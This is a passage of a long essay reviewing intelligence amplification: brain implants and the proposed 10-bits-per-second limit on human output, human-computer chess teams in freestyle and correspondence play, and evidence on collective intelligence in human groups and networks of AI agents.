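To write to the brain, a computer turns the message into a pattern of electrical pulses. The implant's electrodes deliver these to nearby neurons, which fire in response. Cochlear implants do this for deaf people by stimulating the auditory nerve.

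Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out, because reading requires only a sample of neurons. A decoder can work out an intended movement from a few hundred neurons, as long as their activity reflects what the rest are doing. But a pulse of current excites whatever neurons lie near the electrode, including neighbours that normally carry different signals. The human retina, for example, has about 100 types of neuron mixed together across its surface. A device that excites several types at once produces a pattern that no natural image would.

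In some kinds of blindness, the light-sensitive cells die but the cells that send signals down the optic nerve survive. Several companies tried to restore sight by implanting electrodes in the eye to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a video camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work, every patient remained legally blind. The main companies have gone out of business, and their patients still have the abandoned hardware in their eyes.

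Vinge's figure of a million bits per second for a connection into the optic nerve was conservative. The nerve has about a million fibres, and Zheng and Meister calculate that at 50 spikes per second per fibre and 2 bits per spike, it could carry up to 100 million bits per second. No device can yet use that capacity. An implant that produced 100 spots of light, each either on or off and updated ten times a second, would deliver at most 1,000 bits per second, a thousandth of Vinge's figure.

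Neuralink plans a vision implant called Blindsight. In September 2024 American regulators gave it a designation that speeds up their review, but by the end of October 2026 the company had not announced a date for a human trial.

Jiang doubts that an implant could install a physical skill, which would go well beyond restoring a sense. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Copying it into someone with different hands would make them press the wrong keys at the wrong moments. Someone learning to ride a bicycle has to wobble and recover many times, because the skill consists of those recoveries. Jiang accepts that stimulation might speed up such learning and leaves open whether an implant could deliver purely factual knowledge.

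Enthusiasts also imagine implants that provide perfect recall. Extra storage would probably not achieve this, because the brain does not seem to be short of it. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could hold at most about 50 terabytes. A person who memorised at the speed of a champion, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Even if the brain's true capacity were a thousandth of that maximum, it could hold this lifetime of learning more than ten times over. A memory implant would therefore have to improve how the brain records or retrieves experiences, which would require a much better understanding of both processes.

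### Bostrom's case against implants

According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom doubted implants for two reasons besides the dangers of surgery and the competition from healthy eyes and hands. He thought there were probably bottlenecks elsewhere in the brain, and that brains lack a common format for passing ideas to each other.

Neuralink says it has seen no serious harm from its device. That is encouraging, but 21 people are too few to establish that the operation is safe. Even if the true risk of serious harm were 13 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no case among 21 patients. Someone who cannot move or speak may reasonably accept a risk of that size, but someone who only wants to type faster has much less reason to. The risk will probably fall as surgeons gain experience, which could considerably weaken this objection.

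The objection that healthy people already have eyes and hands is harder to answer. A healthy optic nerve already carries far more information than anyone can consciously use, without surgery. For output, the best implants have only just matched the computer mouse. An implant for healthy people would have to outperform typing or speaking by enough to justify brain surgery.

Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 system requires no surgery, but it has the same problem. Meta trained it on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who typed while equipment outside the head measured their brains' magnetic fields. The system therefore recovered from their brains what they were already typing. It may eventually help patients who cannot type.

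Different brains evidently have a good deal in common in how they control movement, which seems at first to contradict Bostrom's point about formats. In October 2026 Neuralink reported moving a decoder trained on one participant to another with 99 per cent of its internal settings unchanged. The transferred decoder outperformed the second participant's previous one, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans.

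But both results concern movement, where everyone has similar arms and the cursor shows at once whether the decoder is right. Bostrom was writing about concepts, and two people's ideas of "justice" or "momentum" depend on what each has read and experienced, with no similar way to check a translation between them. The decoders also read from the brain, while passing an idea to someone else would require writing to that person's brain.

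Vinge offered a better answer to the format problem. He thought that because people learn so flexibly, surgeons might not need to choose the target neurons precisely. A brain could learn what an implant's signals mean, much as a child learns a language, so no one would have to find a common code in advance. This is plausible, since users of cochlear implants learn to understand speech through an unnatural signal. But this approach gives up instant transfer, because the person would still have to learn at the brain's speed.

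### Ten bits per second

Bostrom suspected a bottleneck inside the brain. Zheng and Meister later tried to measure it and concluded that human behaviour conveys information at about 10 bits per second across very different activities.

Typing could be slow because fingers are slow, but some tasks separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. In one record solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 226 bits, or 18 bits per second. Neither competitor was moving quickly while studying, so slow muscles cannot explain the limit.

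Ten bits per second is a round figure for a fairly wide range of estimates. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It gives 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages, although the method used for typing gives about 13 for English speech. The results depend on how much predictability each calculation removes. Even a limit of 50 would be tiny compared with the billion or so bits per second that reach the eyes.

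Some neuroscientists find the result persuasive. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Scientific American that nature seems to have built in a speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said unconscious processes like walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

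A rough calculation in Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* supports Sauerbrei. It considers 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions and updated ten times a second. Describing the body's posture would take 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This is the capacity needed to record any possible sequence of postures. Real walking is repetitive and conveys much less, but a full account of movement could still exceed 10 bits per second. That matters for controlling an artificial leg but matters little for intelligence, because adjusting joints more often does not help a person solve harder problems.

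Angle, who heads Paradromics, mostly accepts the low rate for decisions, but he objects that people want an interface to carry more than decisions. He imagines a game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a picture of a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision carries one bit, so a paralysed player could convey it through a very simple implant while a robot threw the ball, but the player would lose most of what makes the game worth playing. Angle has a commercial interest in high-capacity implants, but he is surely right that a blind person who wants to see a grandchild's face will not be satisfied with a spoken description. This is a good reason to restore rich senses to people who have lost them, but it does not suggest that more capacity would help a healthy person think better.

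A larger gap in the evidence, according to Jiang, is that all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. They cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings in the brain that never shows in behaviour. The cube and card results make such a stream less likely, though the competitors still had to move to show what they remembered. An implant that let someone convey new, deliberate choices at several hundred bits per second would refute the limit.

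Slow output does not imply limited intelligence. A beginner and a world champion each convey just under 5 bits when they choose among 30 legal chess moves, but the champion's move is better because of the thinking behind it. Even grandmasters consider lines of play one at a time, and a player who could follow a thousand at once would have a huge advantage. An implant that made this possible would increase intelligence. Markus Meister calls the inability to think in parallel "a deep mystery", so nobody yet knows what such an implant would have to change.

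### The case for merging with AI

Musk wants healthy people to have implants so that they can live in symbiosis with AI through a high-bandwidth connection, which he has described as Neuralink's long-term purpose. He sees slow human output as the obstacle: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." The futurist Ray Kurzweil and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also predicted that people will merge with AI.

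Musk's argument assumes that communication is what limits a person working with a machine and that an implant could greatly speed it up. Suppose someone spends an hour on a problem with an AI system, 50 minutes thinking and reading and 10 minutes typing. An implant that eliminated the typing would make the person 1.2 times as fast. If typing took 54 minutes of the hour, the same implant would make the person ten times as fast. The value of a faster connection therefore depends on the share of time spent typing, and most hard problems are probably closer to the first case.

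Zheng and Meister reject the other assumption, that a person has many thoughts waiting to get out at once. They call this the "Musk illusion" and compare it to the feeling that one's whole field of vision is sharp, when only the centre is. A person could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels as if all of them were already there, but thoughts come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate for which a telephone would be fast enough.

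After Neuralink's second operation, Musk predicted that its implants would beat the existing record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. On 30 October 2026 he wrote that within a few years they would be faster than the fastest human speech and typing, though Neuralink has published no target date or figure. Beating the fastest typist is a realistic goal, since decoders have improved quickly and do not have to move fingers. A gain of two or three times would also be compatible with Zheng and Meister's estimate, but a hundredfold gain would not.

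The merger argument looks stronger if the implant can read signals before the person expresses anything. Jiang notes that electrodes could pick up attention, fatigue, surprise, an error the person has just noticed, or several words the person might be about to say. An AI system that received these signals might detect that its user had stopped following an explanation and try another one without being asked. These signals skip the slow process of choosing what to say, so the 10-bit limit may not apply to them.

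It would also include things the person had decided to keep private. A word may become active in the brain before a better one replaces it, and people often prepare an action and then cancel it. Software that treated all of these as instructions would send messages its user had decided against. Jiang concludes that users would have to confirm what counts as their own expression, which brings back the slow step for anything that matters. Signals that only help the software adjust its explanations would not need confirmation, and they may be the most useful thing an implant could offer a healthy person.

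Nobody has shown that using AI through a brain implant would make healthy people better at solving problems. A fair test would give the same AI system to two groups of healthy people, one using implants and the other using screens and keyboards, and compare them on varied problems that neither had practised. Neuralink's pivotal trial, which may admit people with ALS, is not designed to make this comparison. Such a test would require healthy volunteers to have brain surgery, though no earlier study gives them much reason to expect it to improve their problem-solving.

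## Do people working with computers outperform computers alone?

Most of what Vinge called intelligence amplification (IA) required no implant, just a person at a keyboard using good software. If people working this way do no better than the software alone, this kind of IA has no advantage over AI.

Vinge suggested chess as a testing ground for human-computer teams. Chess suits the comparison because people, programs and teams can all play it, and every game has a clear result. By 1993 programs could beat almost all human players, and Vinge asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better". He hoped that letting teams into tournaments would help research on intelligence amplification (IA) as much as letting computers in had helped AI. He also thought the decision-support software of the time behaved too much like an oracle, and wanted users to guide the program as well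 as receive its answers.

### Kasparov's experiment

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that examined 200 million moves a second, won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov tried playing with a computer as his partner, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each man had a PC running chess software of his choice and a database of a few million games.

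In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes a match against Topalov in which both players could consult computers. He recalls that the computer removed his fear of a tactical blunder and let him concentrate on strategy. The match ended in a 3–3 draw, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, and he concluded that the computer had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Ten games are too few to measure that effect, and the players had little time to consult their computers. The match also left open whether either player, with a computer's help, would have beaten a computer playing alone.

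In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament that people could enter with any combination of players and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong human player with a fairly weak laptop. Strong grandmasters entered with several computers each, but the winners were two American amateurs who used three computers and were skilled at directing them to look deeply into particular positions. In Kasparov's view, a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had beaten both a strong computer and a strong human with a worse process.

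Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, count eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and report that human-machine teams, known as centaurs, consistently took first place. Chess programs were already stronger than any human by then, so the humans were improving the play of a stronger partner. This is the best evidence in chess for Vinge's hopes. But these wins only show what the best teams could do, and an average team may have done no better than a good computer.

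### When can a weaker partner help?

A team can beat both of its members only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which one to trust when they disagree. Suppose a person and an AI system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. When they agree, the team gives that answer. When they disagree, exactly one is right and the team has to choose. The table shows two invented examples with the same person but different AI systems.

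| | Slightly stronger AI | Much stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 27 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Score of the person alone | 70 | 70 |
| Score of the AI alone | 80 | 95 |
| Score with perfect choices | 90 | 97 |

With the slightly stronger AI, the two disagree on 30 questions. If the team settled these by coin toss, it would get about 15 right and score about 75, which is worse than the AI's 80 alone. To beat the AI, the team has to choose correctly on more than 20 of the 30, or more than two-thirds.

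With the much stronger AI, the team has to choose correctly on more than 27 of 29 disagreements, or about 93 per cent. Even perfect choices would add only two points. In general,

team score = questions both get right + disagreements settled correctly.

If the person's correct answers all fell among the AI's correct answers, no way of choosing could help, however good the person was.

Choosing well between the person's judgment and the machine's is hard, partly because the person is usually both a member of the team and the one who decides. Someone who overrules the machine whenever they feel confident will improve the results only if they tend to feel confident when the machine is wrong.

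Shoresh and Loewenstein measured the difficulty with simulated teams. Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves, stood in for the person and played at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When they recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of the chess engine Stockfish. The scores below are percentages of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win.

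| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 40.0 |
| Leela alone | 35.2 |
| Team managed by a chess expert | up to 50.1 |
| Team managed by a program trained on game results | 54.4 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 79.9 |

Choosing at random between Maia's and Leela's moves gave a score between those of the two. When the expert manager, a stronger version of Stockfish, chose instead, the team outscored both members. Making the manager even stronger hardly helped, probably because it evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. The next moves came from Maia and Leela, which might not find the right follow-up.

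The trained manager did better even though nobody had taught it chess or shown it the recommended moves. It saw only the position and learned from results which partner to trust there. For this team, knowledge of the partners mattered more than knowledge of chess. But the expert at its strongest setting would have scored 94.2 per cent playing alone, so anyone who had it would have done better without the team.

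The oracle's 79.9 shows how much the other managers missed, but it overstates what a person could achieve. The oracle tested each recommended move against a copy of the opponent before choosing, which no player can do in a real game.

The researchers then paired the same Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. At the smallest gap in strength, both managers still beat Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. At larger gaps, neither manager improved on Leela. The oracle still did so by using Maia's moves sparingly, so the weaker player's contribution seems to lie in a few important decisions that are very hard to identify.

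These results cast some doubt on a popular lesson from the 2005 tournament, that a human partner needs skill with machines but hardly any skill at chess. The trained manager, which was not taught chess, fell behind the expert once one partner was clearly stronger, as computers already were in 2005. However, the simulation left out much of what human teams did. Its managers could only choose between two finished suggestions, while the amateurs in 2005 changed the suggestions by telling their computers what to examine.

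### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is the longest-running competitive test of people working with computers. Players send their moves over the internet and can think about each one for days or weeks. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any software they like, so every serious competitor is now a human-computer team.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), an American who won the 32nd world championship, gives an example of what the human part of the team used to contribute. For one position, a 2014 book on openings considered only castling, which leads to an endgame with an extra pawn for White. Engines of the time rated castling highly because of the pawn, although Black could block the position and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and won a different endgame. The win was too far ahead for the engines to find.

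In a 2017 game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Edwards played a new move that seemed at first to lose a piece. People and engines had both overlooked it because its strength became visible only several moves later. Edwards calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, proposes the same division of labour, with low confidence. A computer can't examine every possible line deeply, so a person can help by suggesting which ones to examine.

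That contribution shrank quickly once engines began to use neural networks to evaluate positions. Edwards dates the change to roughly the two years before his 2023 article. He checked his old games with the new engines and found serious errors in almost every game.

Edwards's title, won in a final played from 2020 to 2022, shows how hard it had become to win a game. He won two games and drew 14. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came after an opponent made a clerical error in entering a move, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding those cases, there was one ordinary win in 120 games, by another player. Edwards had spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game, without success.

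*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the next final. All ten wins followed the sudden death of one competitor, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. In *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), a correspondence grandmaster writes that around 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are drawn.

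Edwards still sees a role for the human, mainly in steering the game toward positions that engines handle least well. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he recommends openings that fix the pawns in place and allow long manoeuvres, even when the engine rates the position as exactly equal. He tried this against the Russian player Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He believed a long manoeuvre would let him force the next pawn advance he needed, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried a different plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

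He also warns that human preferences can now hurt the team's results. For example, he would risk a loss if he played his favourite defence as Black, the Kan Sicilian. A person who overrules the engine out of habit makes the team weaker than the engine alone.

### Do the draws prove that the human adds nothing?

The run of draws is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sides in every game are teams. If human advice strengthened every team equally, they would still draw with one another. Chess may also be a draw whenever both sides play properly, as Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in the nineteenth century. If so, a team somewhat better than an engine might have no way of beating it from the usual starting position.

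The correspondence finals include no engines playing without a human partner. A fair test would include them, with the same hardware and thinking time as the teams. The organisers could start the games from risky, unbalanced positions, as the Top Chess Engine Championship does to avoid too many draws between programs. If teams scored better than the engines from both sides of these positions, the human would still be adding strength.

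A new scoring system proposed by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar may at least separate the teams. It gives 5 points for a win and splits 4 points in a draw, 3–1 if one side has more material left and 2–2 if not. A tournament with 13 players and 78 games was due to begin testing it in November 2025. Even if the tournament produces a clear ranking, some of the differences could come from better hardware or more computing time.

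The LessWrong post treats the survival of correspondence chess as a sign that people still contribute. This is a weak sign, because people keep up hobbies for many reasons. Interest in the game also looks mixed. The ICCF started the 34th final with 15 players because it could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter, but entries to the tournaments in which players earn titles rose from 1,023 in 2023 to 1,086 in 2024.

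The freestyle results and Edwards's games show fairly clearly that people added strength in 2005 and sometimes still did in 2017. By the early 2020s, any contribution they still made was too small to win games at the top level. A player who simply copied a good engine's moves would probably also have drawn nearly every game.

### Did intelligence amplification succeed?

On one view, intelligence amplification (IA) has clearly happened, because people with computers now do things that no person could do before. A correspondence player with an engine, for example, plays far better chess than Deep Blue did. By Vinge's broad standard for IA, computers have amplified chess players' intelligence for decades.

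Chess players keep some of the improvement when they play without a computer. Kasparov points out that a child anywhere can now practise against a top-level opponent at home. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, and his record as the youngest stood until 1991. By 2010 players had broken it twenty times, and Sergey Karjakin had earned the title at 12. Top players now make fewer mistakes. About 75 per cent of the games in Steinitz's 1886 title match ended in a win, compared with less than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches up to 2022. Computers very likely helped, though better coaching and more professional players probably account for part of the change.

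The other answer is that human-computer teams were a passing stage, because the added ability comes from the machine. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) distinguish augmentation from synergy. A system augments people if they perform better with it than without it. It produces synergy only if the team performs better than its stronger member. In the invented example, the person who always accepts the much stronger AI's answer rises from 70 correct answers to 95. That is a large augmentation but no synergy, because the AI would score 95 without the person.

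In chess, teams of people and computers outperformed computers alone for some years, then lost most or all of their advantage as the machines improved much faster than their human partners. That loss matters more than the early lead for Vinge's forecast that intelligence amplification (IA) would be the easier road. The order of events is weaker evidence against the forecast. A machine playing alone beat the world champion a year before Kasparov first played with a computer partner, but this does not fully refute the forecast, because a strong player with a good program might have beaten the champion sooner if anyone had arranged such a match.

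Two articles from 2023 draw opposite lessons from this history for other kinds of work. *The centaur programmer* (2023) starts from the 2005 freestyle tournament and argues that programmers working with AI will be more effective than AI alone. Edwards starts from the correspondence championship and expects accounting, medicine, law and many other professions to come under stress within a decade. The first argument uses only the early part of the record. The advantage of working with a computer later faded in chess, and programmers would need to know why before relying on that argument.

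Edwards's analogy has a weakness too, because chess suits machines unusually well. The rules never change, the goal is fixed, and both players see the whole board. Kasparov contrasts chess with poker, where players cannot see one another's cards, though he adds that computers were already getting better at it. In most jobs, people know things that nobody has told the machine. A programmer may have learned in a meeting that the customer wants something different from the written specification, and a doctor may notice that a patient is understating their pain.

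An AI system without that information will make mistakes that its human partner can catch, however well it reasons. The team then meets both conditions for outperforming its members, because the two make different errors and the person often knows when the missing fact matters. Making the system more skilled would not by itself remove the team's advantage, but giving it access to the meeting or the patient might.

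## Can a network of people become a superhuman intelligence?

A person can still help a machine by providing information it lacks, and people help one another in the same way. A company or a scientific field combines the knowledge of thousands of people. Vinge and Bostrom both thought a large enough group, connected well enough, might become superhuman.

### What would count?

Bostrom calls the idea collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the online reading group on his book, describes it as many smaller intellects that interact, and whose overall performance improves with more members or better organisation. Bostrom required such a system to far outperform any existing one across many general fields. An aircraft maker can build an airliner, which no individual could do, but it is not a collective superintelligence, because its skill covers only a few fields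 and it is one of the existing systems that a superintelligence would have to surpass.

Bostrom's definition requires only that a network perform well enough, not that it "wake up", as Vinge imagined in 1993. Vinge (2010) also described a more gradual change. He saw the combination of people and cloud computing as evidence that human culture was already changing radically, and he hoped this route would let something like humanity guide later progress.

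A separate literature on the "global brain" compares people to neurons and communication networks to the connections between them. It includes Peter Russell's 1982 book of that name and later work by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. The comparison gives no way to calculate how much better the network would be at solving problems than its individual members.

Organisations can also be slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large chain of shops. An employee reacts about as fast as any individual would, and the company adds no further thought at that moment. The company had used its intelligence earlier to design the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months.

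### Averaging many estimates

The simplest way to combine people's knowledge is to average their guesses. Suppose n people estimate the length of a bridge. Each person's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. Adding up the errors gives n variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, so

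variance of the total error = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

Averaging divides the total by n, which divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n, so the average of a hundred people's estimates is ten times as accurate as one person's estimate. If the errors are correlated, a larger group shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/n part, so the standard deviation cannot fall below σ√ρ. The table shows the result in metres when σ is 100 metres.

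| People | Independent errors | Correlation 0.04 | Correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 53 | 66 |
| 25 | 20 | 28 | 53 |
| 100 | 10 | 22 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 |

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.25, the average guess of a crowd of any size is no more accurate than that of four independent people. Errors become correlated when people read the same news, had the same training or heard one another's guesses first. Adding one person with a different source of information can therefore improve the average more than adding thousands of similar people. Averaging also works only for answers such as numerical estimates, so it can't turn a hundred failed proofs into a valid one.

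### Dividing work, markets and records

Groups can also divide a problem, so that each member needs to understand only part of it. The designers of an aircraft engine don't need to know how the cabin doors lock, as long as someone has specified how the parts fit together.

Markets coordinate people who never meet. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if some event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 70 per cent chance will buy at 60 cents, expecting to gain 10 cents on average, and the purchase pushes the price up. People with good private information therefore have a reason to trade on it, and the price comes to reflect what the traders know.

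Shared records let a group keep knowledge after its members leave. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy as a whole. They consider the system more intelligent than the scribe. *SRG 4* also lists printing, currency, finance and better government among the changes that made organisations smarter in the past.

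Over thousands of years, these inventions enormously increased what humanity could do. That is good evidence that organisation matters, and it fits Bostrom's expectation of gradual improvement better than the idea of a sudden awakening.

### Why adding people brings less and less

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Five people have 10 such links, 50 have 1,225 and 1,000 have 499,500. In a hierarchy where everyone except the person at the top reports to one superior, 1,000 people need only 999 links. But a manager who receives reports from ten people passes on a summary, which may leave out the detail needed to solve a problem.

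Some work cannot be divided. If a project takes one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in sequence, ten people need at least 10 + 90/10 = 19 days. A hundred people need at least 10.9 days, and no number of people can finish in less than 10. *Superintelligence 5* compares ten people searching the internet for a fact with one person who thinks ten times as fast. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the time, while the ten people may be only slightly quicker than one.

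Members' incentives can also conflict with the group's goals. An employee may hide bad news from a manager, and a department may protect its budget even when this harms the company. One participant in the reading group pointed out that doctoral students usually need a publishable result within a few years, so those who attempt something very ambitious and fail tend to leave research.

Another participant thought poor organisation was the main thing holding science back. Based on four lists of significant advances, he claimed that advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He thought the number of scientists had probably grown by about as much. If so, adding scientists had achieved almost nothing, and better organisation could have an effect like that of a fast singularity.

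A physicist in the same discussion replied that scientists had made the easy discoveries first. The earliest experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple enough for many laboratories. Within a few years, a publishable result required stacking several flawless layers with wires in exact positions. The physicist also asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

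The claim is weak on that question because a list of great advances may include about as many from each period regardless of how much people discover, which makes it a poor measure of total output. Still, adding researchers would bring diminishing returns under either explanation, and only the first problem would be easy to fix.

### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Psychologists have tested whether some small groups are generally more capable than others, as some individuals are. Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported the best-known result in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010). They put 699 people in groups of two to five and gave the groups varied tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about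 43 per cent of the variation in their scores.

This "c factor" correlated only weakly with the average IQ of a group's members (0.15) and with the highest IQ among them (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, which the team attributed to women's higher average scores on the emotion test.

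Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, found strong support for a collective intelligence factor in 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How members worked together predicted a group's score best, ahead of their individual skill. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, note that all 22 studies came from Woolley's circle of researchers, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out studies by other researchers, most of which disagree.

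Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their studies, the members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in intelligence between groups.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) tried to settle the matter in *g versus c* by pooling the available studies. They found that the c factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a further task, compared with only 0.06 for members' average IQ, which seems to favour Woolley. However, the IQ figure came from just five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had put it at 0.28 on average, about the same as the c factor's. Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in all their attempts, but all the independent attempts had failed at least in part.

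More recent work suggests that a single factor is too simple. *High-performing teams* found that two factors, one resembling knowledge and the other reasoning, fitted the scores of 29 student groups better than one. That sample is small, but Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data from 22 studies with the same numbers of people and groups as the 2021 analysis, and now also favour a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

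Even if Woolley is entirely right, the result is little evidence of superhuman ability, because the c factor ranks groups against other groups and doesn't show that any of them outperformed its best member. The groups were also tiny and worked together for only an hour or two. The studies do support the more modest claim that how people work together probably affects their results, though nobody has established how much it matters compared with who is in the group.

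### Crowds at chess, mathematics and forecasting

Larger collaborations test this more directly. In 1999 Kasparov played one game of chess over the internet against "the World", a team that anyone could join. Four young experts suggested moves, and team members discussed them on a forum and voted on each move. Kasparov won, but only after a long and difficult game.

The World played far better than its average voter could have. Much of the credit belongs to one adviser, Irina Krush, and the people who helped her organise the forum's analysis. Voters could also consult chess programs. Voting alone would probably have produced much weaker moves, because most players overlook the same difficult ideas and adding voters does not correct a shared mistake. A single game is also weak evidence, and the World lost it to one person.

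Mathematicians have had more success. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a known result in combinatorics, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Contributors to this Polymath project posted small, unfinished ideas, and they had a proof within weeks. Because every comment stayed on the page, people could build on suggestions that the original contributors had been unable to develop.

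A later Polymath project was very good at refining proofs, but it depended on individuals to find the initial approach. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. The project greatly reduced that distance by improving separate parts of his argument. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that reduced it further, and the group improved on his result.

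Forecasting suits groups especially well, because people can average probabilities. In a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers put some forecasters into teams whose members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. The teams were more accurate than people working alone, and teams of the best forecasters did better still. Prediction markets also did well, though carefully weighted averages of the teams' forecasts could match or beat them. These gains came from estimating the chances of events that people already understood fairly well.

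### From people to AI agents

Researchers have since applied the idea to networks of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and take actions. Evans and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that the usual picture of a single machine mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They say every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, as primate groups grew and people developed language, writing and law. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents.

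Evans and colleagues also find social behaviour inside single models. Their research suggests that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate a debate among several points of view as they work through a problem, which the researchers call a "society of thought". It also suggests that strengthening the debate makes the answers more accurate. Training that rewards only correct answers increases this behaviour. The researchers imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives each copy part of the problem, and combines the results.

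The debate inside a single model is weaker evidence for networks than they suggest, because a model that can argue with itself can have some of the benefits of a group without communication links. The historical pattern may also have arisen because nobody could enlarge a human brain, so joining brains together was the only way to grow, whereas engineers can enlarge a model. And if agents came to outnumber people a hundred to one, most of the network's growth would come from AI, and Vinge's network of people would become a version of the AI route, as Bostrom's awakened Internet did.

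*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) makes the related argument that the connections between agents matter more than the agents' ability. It cites Woolley's 2010 study as showing almost no link between collective intelligence and members' IQ. But the study reported a weak link, and Bates and Gupta found a very strong one, so the claim is an unreliable basis for a theory of AI societies.

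### Teams of agents on the same budget

A team of agents usually makes many more calls to a model than a single agent, so it may win simply by using more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and teams the same tools and the same limit on total steps. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent on five of the six sets of tasks.

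| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

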